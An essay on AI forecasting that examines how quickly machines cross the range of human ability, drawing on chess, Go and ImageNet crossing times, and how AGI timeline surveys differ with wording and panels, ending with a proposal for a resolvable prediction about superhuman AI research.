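In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used a similar diagram to conclude that building a machine with the village idiot's general ability would almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it was much smarter than any human. A machine that moved along the line at a steady pace would spend a long time below us, then quickly pass everyone from the idiot to Einstein, which would look to us like a sudden leap.

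This argument combines claims about how far intelligence can exceed Einstein's, how similar human brains are, and how long machines will take to cross the human range. The third claim could be false even if the first two are true.

### Similar brains and broken cars

Katja Grace, who leads the forecasting project AI Impacts, objected in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) to the inference that because human brains are similar, AI will progress quickly from the level of the least capable humans to that of the most capable. She asks readers to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. Someone building a car from scratch might conclude from this similarity that once their car matches the slowest, it will soon match the fastest.

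That would be a mistake, because a slow car may be a fast one with a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could fix it in an afternoon, and almost all the work of designing a fast car has already gone into it, while none has gone into the home-made car. Similarly, a person who does badly on mental tasks may have a brain of the same design as Einstein's, but with a fault. Grace's most extreme example is a dead person, whose brain closely resembles a living one. Computers outperformed dead people at mental tasks long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that they would soon outperform living people.

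Grace also argues that people would differ in intelligence no matter how hard brains were to design. Suppose each child has on average one new harmful mutation that affects the brain, and natural selection removes 2% of the existing ones in each generation. The average number per person then settles at 50, because 2% of 50 is one. If chance alone decides who has more, most people will have between about 36 and 64. This spread depends only on the mutation rate and the strength of selection, so an engineer could not learn from it how to improve the design.

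Grace says the objection would not apply if the harm from one typical mutation were about as large as the gain from one typical design improvement. The human spread would then be informative. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* suggests other evidence that would help, such as a finding that people whose brains spend more energy on thinking are much cleverer. That would suggest that simply making a machine bigger could make it much more capable. But developers can now test this directly on machines, so they have little reason to infer it from people.

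### How the scale changes the width

Yudkowsky's diagram also needs a scale. It is an example of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the linear model of intelligence, which ranks all minds on a single line. Even if such a ranking existed, it wouldn't determine how far apart the minds are.

Suppose one intelligence scale puts a chimpanzee at 50, the village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100. The gap between the two men is a quarter of the gap between the idiot and the chimpanzee. A second scale replaces each score x with 2^(x/5), which gives the chimpanzee about 1,000, the idiot about 262,000 and Einstein about 1,049,000. The gap between the two men is now about three times the gap between the idiot and the chimpanzee. Both scales put the three in the same order, so a test that only ranks them can't show which scale is right. One person may say that Einstein was slightly more intelligent than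 his colleagues and that a little intelligence makes a huge difference in physics, while another says that he was vastly more intelligent. They may be describing the same facts.

AI Impacts gives several examples in which the human range looks wide. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The best runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design. These ratios describe output, which may also reflect training, motivation or luck, so they don't show that ability itself varies by a factor of ten.

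On the Elo scale, the range of human chess skill is wider than the gap between the best human and perfect play. A beginner is 2,082 points below Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, which is 718 points below Regan's estimate of perfect play. That estimate may be too low, but a diagram that put the chess equivalent of Einstein near the low end of this scale would be badly wrong.

### Years from beginner to champion

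For a forecast, the most useful measure of the range is how long machines take to cross it. In 2020 AI Impacts published estimates for five tasks:

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
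| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The start of the chess range is uncertain. AI Impacts took it from a graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a machine rated 800 in 1957, but Moravec gave no source for that rating. Another unsourced graph puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950. The end is better established, because in 2006 the Swedish list rated the program Rybka at 2902, higher than any human before or since. Counting from 1957 to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 would give 40 years, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player.

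These dates imply that chess programs gained about 43 points a year while they were within the human range. From 2006 to 2020 the top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year. Engine ratings drift, so the second figure is rough, but there is no sign that progress jumped or paused as programs passed the best humans.

The early history of computer chess is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's view that machines spend most of their development below human level. The first complete chess program, from 1957, may already have played like a human beginner, in which case chess programs took almost no time to reach the bottom of the human range. A defender could reply that a human beginner at chess already has a normal adult's general intelligence, which chess programs never had to develop.

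*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, although AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol the year before. In May 2017 AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, but three games are too few to show who was better. In October DeepMind announced a version that had won 89 of 100 games against the one that played Ke Jie. Under the Elo formula, the new version would win more than half its games against Ke Jie as long as the old one could win more than 11% of its games against him.

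The ImageNet figure measures a much shorter distance, though it looks like the best evidence for a narrow range. Solvers had five guesses at what each photograph showed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used as its starting point the median score of five people who tried the task without training. That median was 81%, and their scores ranged from 74% to 89%. The end point was the 5.1% error rate of the better of two researchers who had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred images.

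People don't compete at labelling photographs, so nobody knows how well a person could do after years of practice. The human range for ImageNet therefore runs from an untrained person to one with some practice, while the range for chess extends to the best player in history. The program that reached the bottom of the ImageNet range in 2012 had an error rate of 15.3%, still worse than the best of the five untrained people. If AI Impacts had measured chess from an untrained player to someone who had studied for a few weeks, programs would have crossed the range in far less than 49 years.

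The amount of progress made in a year also varies widely. A few enthusiasts with slow computers wrote the early chess programs, while large companies were competing on ImageNet by 2015. Results on the expert questions in GPQA suggest how fast models can now cross the human range. The best model was just above the non-experts in late 2023 and far above the average expert by December 2024. This range extends only to the average expert, so it too is narrower than the one in chess.

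These cases are good evidence against the idea that machines must pass from weak to outstanding human performance almost at once, but they don't reliably predict how many years the next task will take. Most of them are games, chosen because somebody kept records. AI Impacts also warns that past crossing times would be less useful for forecasting if machines began to improve themselves.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

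In 2025 Yudkowsky replied on social media to a critic who had called the diagram completely wrong. He agreed that he had underestimated the distance, by which he meant the time it takes to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He did not withdraw his claim that there is vast room above Einstein, and didn't think the criticism was about that claim.

He was right to separate how long a machine spends within the human range from how far it can improve beyond it, because the first is no evidence of the second. Chess programs took decades to cross the human range and then gained hundreds more rating points.

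Yudkowsky also played down the error. He argued that models had spent less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, in the human range, and that they had arguably not reached the village idiot's level until 2024. But in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had expected a leap within weeks or hours. That prediction was about an AI that rapidly improves itself, so slow progress before such an AI exists doesn't refute it, though it does mean that nobody can predict a leap from the diagram alone.

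Some of his defenders argue that language models are a special case. These models learn by imitating human text, and the internet holds a huge amount of ordinary writing but very little by people like Einstein. Training on it could quickly bring a model to the level of the typical author, after which progress would be slow for lack of better examples. Others say that the models make up for mediocre reasoning with vast knowledge, which lets them match people on many tasks without learning as quickly. On either view, a different kind of AI might still cross the range of human ability very quickly.

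AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, partly supports the view that machines pass through the range of human ability quickly. It learned by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. In less than two days of training, it went from random moves to beating the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. But researchers had been working on Go programs for almost 50 years before anyone could build one that learned like this. The time it takes to cross the human range can therefore mean the training time of one system or the years of research behind it, and the two can differ by a factor of thousands.

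The imitation argument also predicts a slowdown that METR's measurements don't show. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown at least as fast as before since companies began to rely less on imitation alone and more on training by trial and error. If the original claim applies only to a kind of AI that nobody has built, it can't be tested yet.

### The human in the question

Forecasters often simply ask people when machines will reach a stated human level. The answers differ by decades, partly because the stated level varies from one question to another.

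The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one of the most detailed definitions of AGI. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The baseline is professionals' performance in 2025, and the system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. A footnote describes the threshold as "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a considerably higher standard than the 90th percentile.

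AI Impacts asks researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition doesn't specify whether these are typical workers or the best ones. AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, from a survey in December 2024. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio gives the medians in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

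Metaculus defines its AGI questions by lists of tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation. It must also score 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, and explore the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. The stronger question requires a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, two demanding sets of exam and programming questions, and a robot that can assemble a model car. The medians below come from Metaculus's list of AGI questions in late July 2026.

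| Question | Human level | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Conversation like a person's, 75th percentile of students in mathematics, fixed scores elsewhere | 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Conversation like a person's, fixed scores elsewhere | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Better and cheaper than human workers at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

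The last figure is not directly comparable with the others. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median year if that happens is 2050. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, the overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The panel's 75% date if AGI arrives is 2065, so the overall chance by then is 75% of 80%, or 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in about 2057.

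The more demanding questions mostly have later dates. Passing four fixed tests, for example, is easier than beating strong professionals in every office job. The AI Impacts question doesn't fit this pattern. Its "every task" seems to include physical work and allows no exceptions, so its definition looks harder to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's, but its median is eight years earlier.

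### Different panels

The forecasters also differ. Anyone can join Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed invited experts, superforecasters and members of the public in April and May 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after those invited by mistake were removed. According to Portfolio, the sample probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at such venues.

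Forecasts can vary widely depending on who is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked different groups when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. On AGI, the superforecasters' median was 2047, only three years before the experts'.

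The date of the survey matters too. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasts can start to look dated while a survey is still running. The Forecasting Research Institute's three groups expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be between three and four hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

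Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers that gave far earlier dates. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% of respondents said that it already existed. Even with a random sample, that figure would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The result could reflect the lower bar, the choice of researchers or recent news about AI, and the poll can't separate these effects.

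### The same experts, two wordings

An experiment within AI Impacts' 2023 survey gives much cleaner evidence about the effect of wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey of 2,778 researchers. Some answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, and others about the "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups came from the same population at the same time, so differences between the groups can't explain much of the gap in their answers.

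For machine intelligence, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. For full automation it reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later.

If anything, full automation should come first. An occupation is a task or a collection of tasks, so a world in which machines can do every task better and more cheaply is one in which they can do every occupation. Therefore

P(every task by a given year) ≤ P(every occupation by that year).

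The two groups' forecasts break this rule, much as people's estimates about Linda do. In both cases, the contradiction is only between different groups' answers. Neither group was asked when companies would adopt the machines, which might have explained a delay.

One possible cause is that respondents asked about full automation first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon or a mathematician may remind people of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Portfolio reports that the gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey, with full automation forecast for 2098, and that the survey's authors don't know why it is so large.

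A gap of this size makes it hard to interpret the eight-year difference between AI Impacts' date of 2042 and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050. That difference might vanish or reverse if both panels answered the same question. The shift to earlier dates across AI Impacts' own surveys is more informative, because their wording has stayed nearly the same.

Some forecasters avoid human scores by asking what an employer would do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that the leading AI company would keep even if that meant firing all its human software engineers. This definition covers whatever the company values, including speed and reliability, and it needs no test. But no company faces that choice, so somebody has to guess what it would do. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a human standard for superintelligence, defining it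 as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". This specifies which humans to compare the AI with, but not how much better it must be or how many tasks count as "virtually all".

### A question that can be settled

Two people could watch the same events and still disagree about whether the prediction "AI will be superhuman at research by 2028" had come true. For them to be able to settle it, the prediction must specify the task, the people the AI is compared with, the conditions, the measure, the margin, the date and who will decide.

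"By 2028" can mean before 2028 begins or before it ends. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Someone who trusted them would expect a "yes" only on the second reading. The version below uses 31 December 2028 as the deadline.

"Research" could mean anything from debugging an experiment to choosing a field's next problem. One automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop, but GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 has beaten the best of about three specialists per task at designing experiments, so the prediction has already come true if "research" is defined narrowly enough. If the forecaster means whole projects, the task could be 60 machine-learning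 projects, each starting from a written question and ending with a report and working code. A committee with no ties to AI companies would write the questions and keep them secret until the test.

The baseline group could be 60 researchers, one per project, drawn at random from volunteers who have been first author of a paper at a leading machine-learning conference in the past three years. The organisers would match them to projects in their specialty. This group would be far stronger than the general public, but not the best in the world. If the prediction was about the best researchers, the organisers would have to recruit them instead.

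The system and the researcher each get four weeks, the same computing budget for experiments, and access to the web. The system gets no human help after it receives the question, and running it may cost at most five times the researcher's pay, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

The hardest condition to set is whether the researchers may use AI. They must not use the system being tested, but if they can use no AI at all, the baseline describes a way of working that few researchers still follow. Some at the leading companies already leave all their coding to AI. A reasonable compromise is to allow any AI tool released before 2026, which keeps the baseline fixed while the machines improve. Comparing a system with professionals' performance in 2025 has the same advantage.

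To compare the reports, three specialists who don't know who wrote each one would choose the one that better answers the question. Another team would rerun the main experiment in each report. If one side's result doesn't replicate, that side would lose the comparison, and if neither does, the system would lose. The specialists should also guess which report came from the system. If they usually guess right, they might be judging its style.

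The margin could be 45 wins out of 60. A system only as good as a typical researcher in the group would win half its comparisons on average, and would reach 45 wins by luck in about one test in 15,000. A system with a true win rate of 65% would pass about 7% of the time, and one with a rate of 85% about 99% of the time. A 75% win rate puts the system at about the 75th percentile of these researchers, or somewhat higher, since good researchers sometimes have bad months and lose to weaker rivals. Someone who thinks "superhuman" should mean more could require more wins.

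The rewritten question is:

> Will a study published by 30 June 2029 report that an AI system that was completed by 31 December 2028 won at least 45 of 60 blind comparisons with published machine-learning researchers on four-week projects, under the conditions above?

The question also needs a rule for when nobody runs the study. At $20,000 per researcher per month, the researchers' time alone would cost $1.2 million. If a missing study counts as "no", a forecaster who is certain that AI will be good enough might still give a low probability, because the study may not get funded. It is better to void the question in that case and ask separately whether the study will take place.

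The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the expense by letting its panel decide whether AGI exists. This is almost certain to produce an answer, but the panellists might change their idea of a 90th-percentile professional over the years, or disagree about it from the start. A fixed test at least ensures that two forecasters who give 20% and 70% are disagreeing about the same event.
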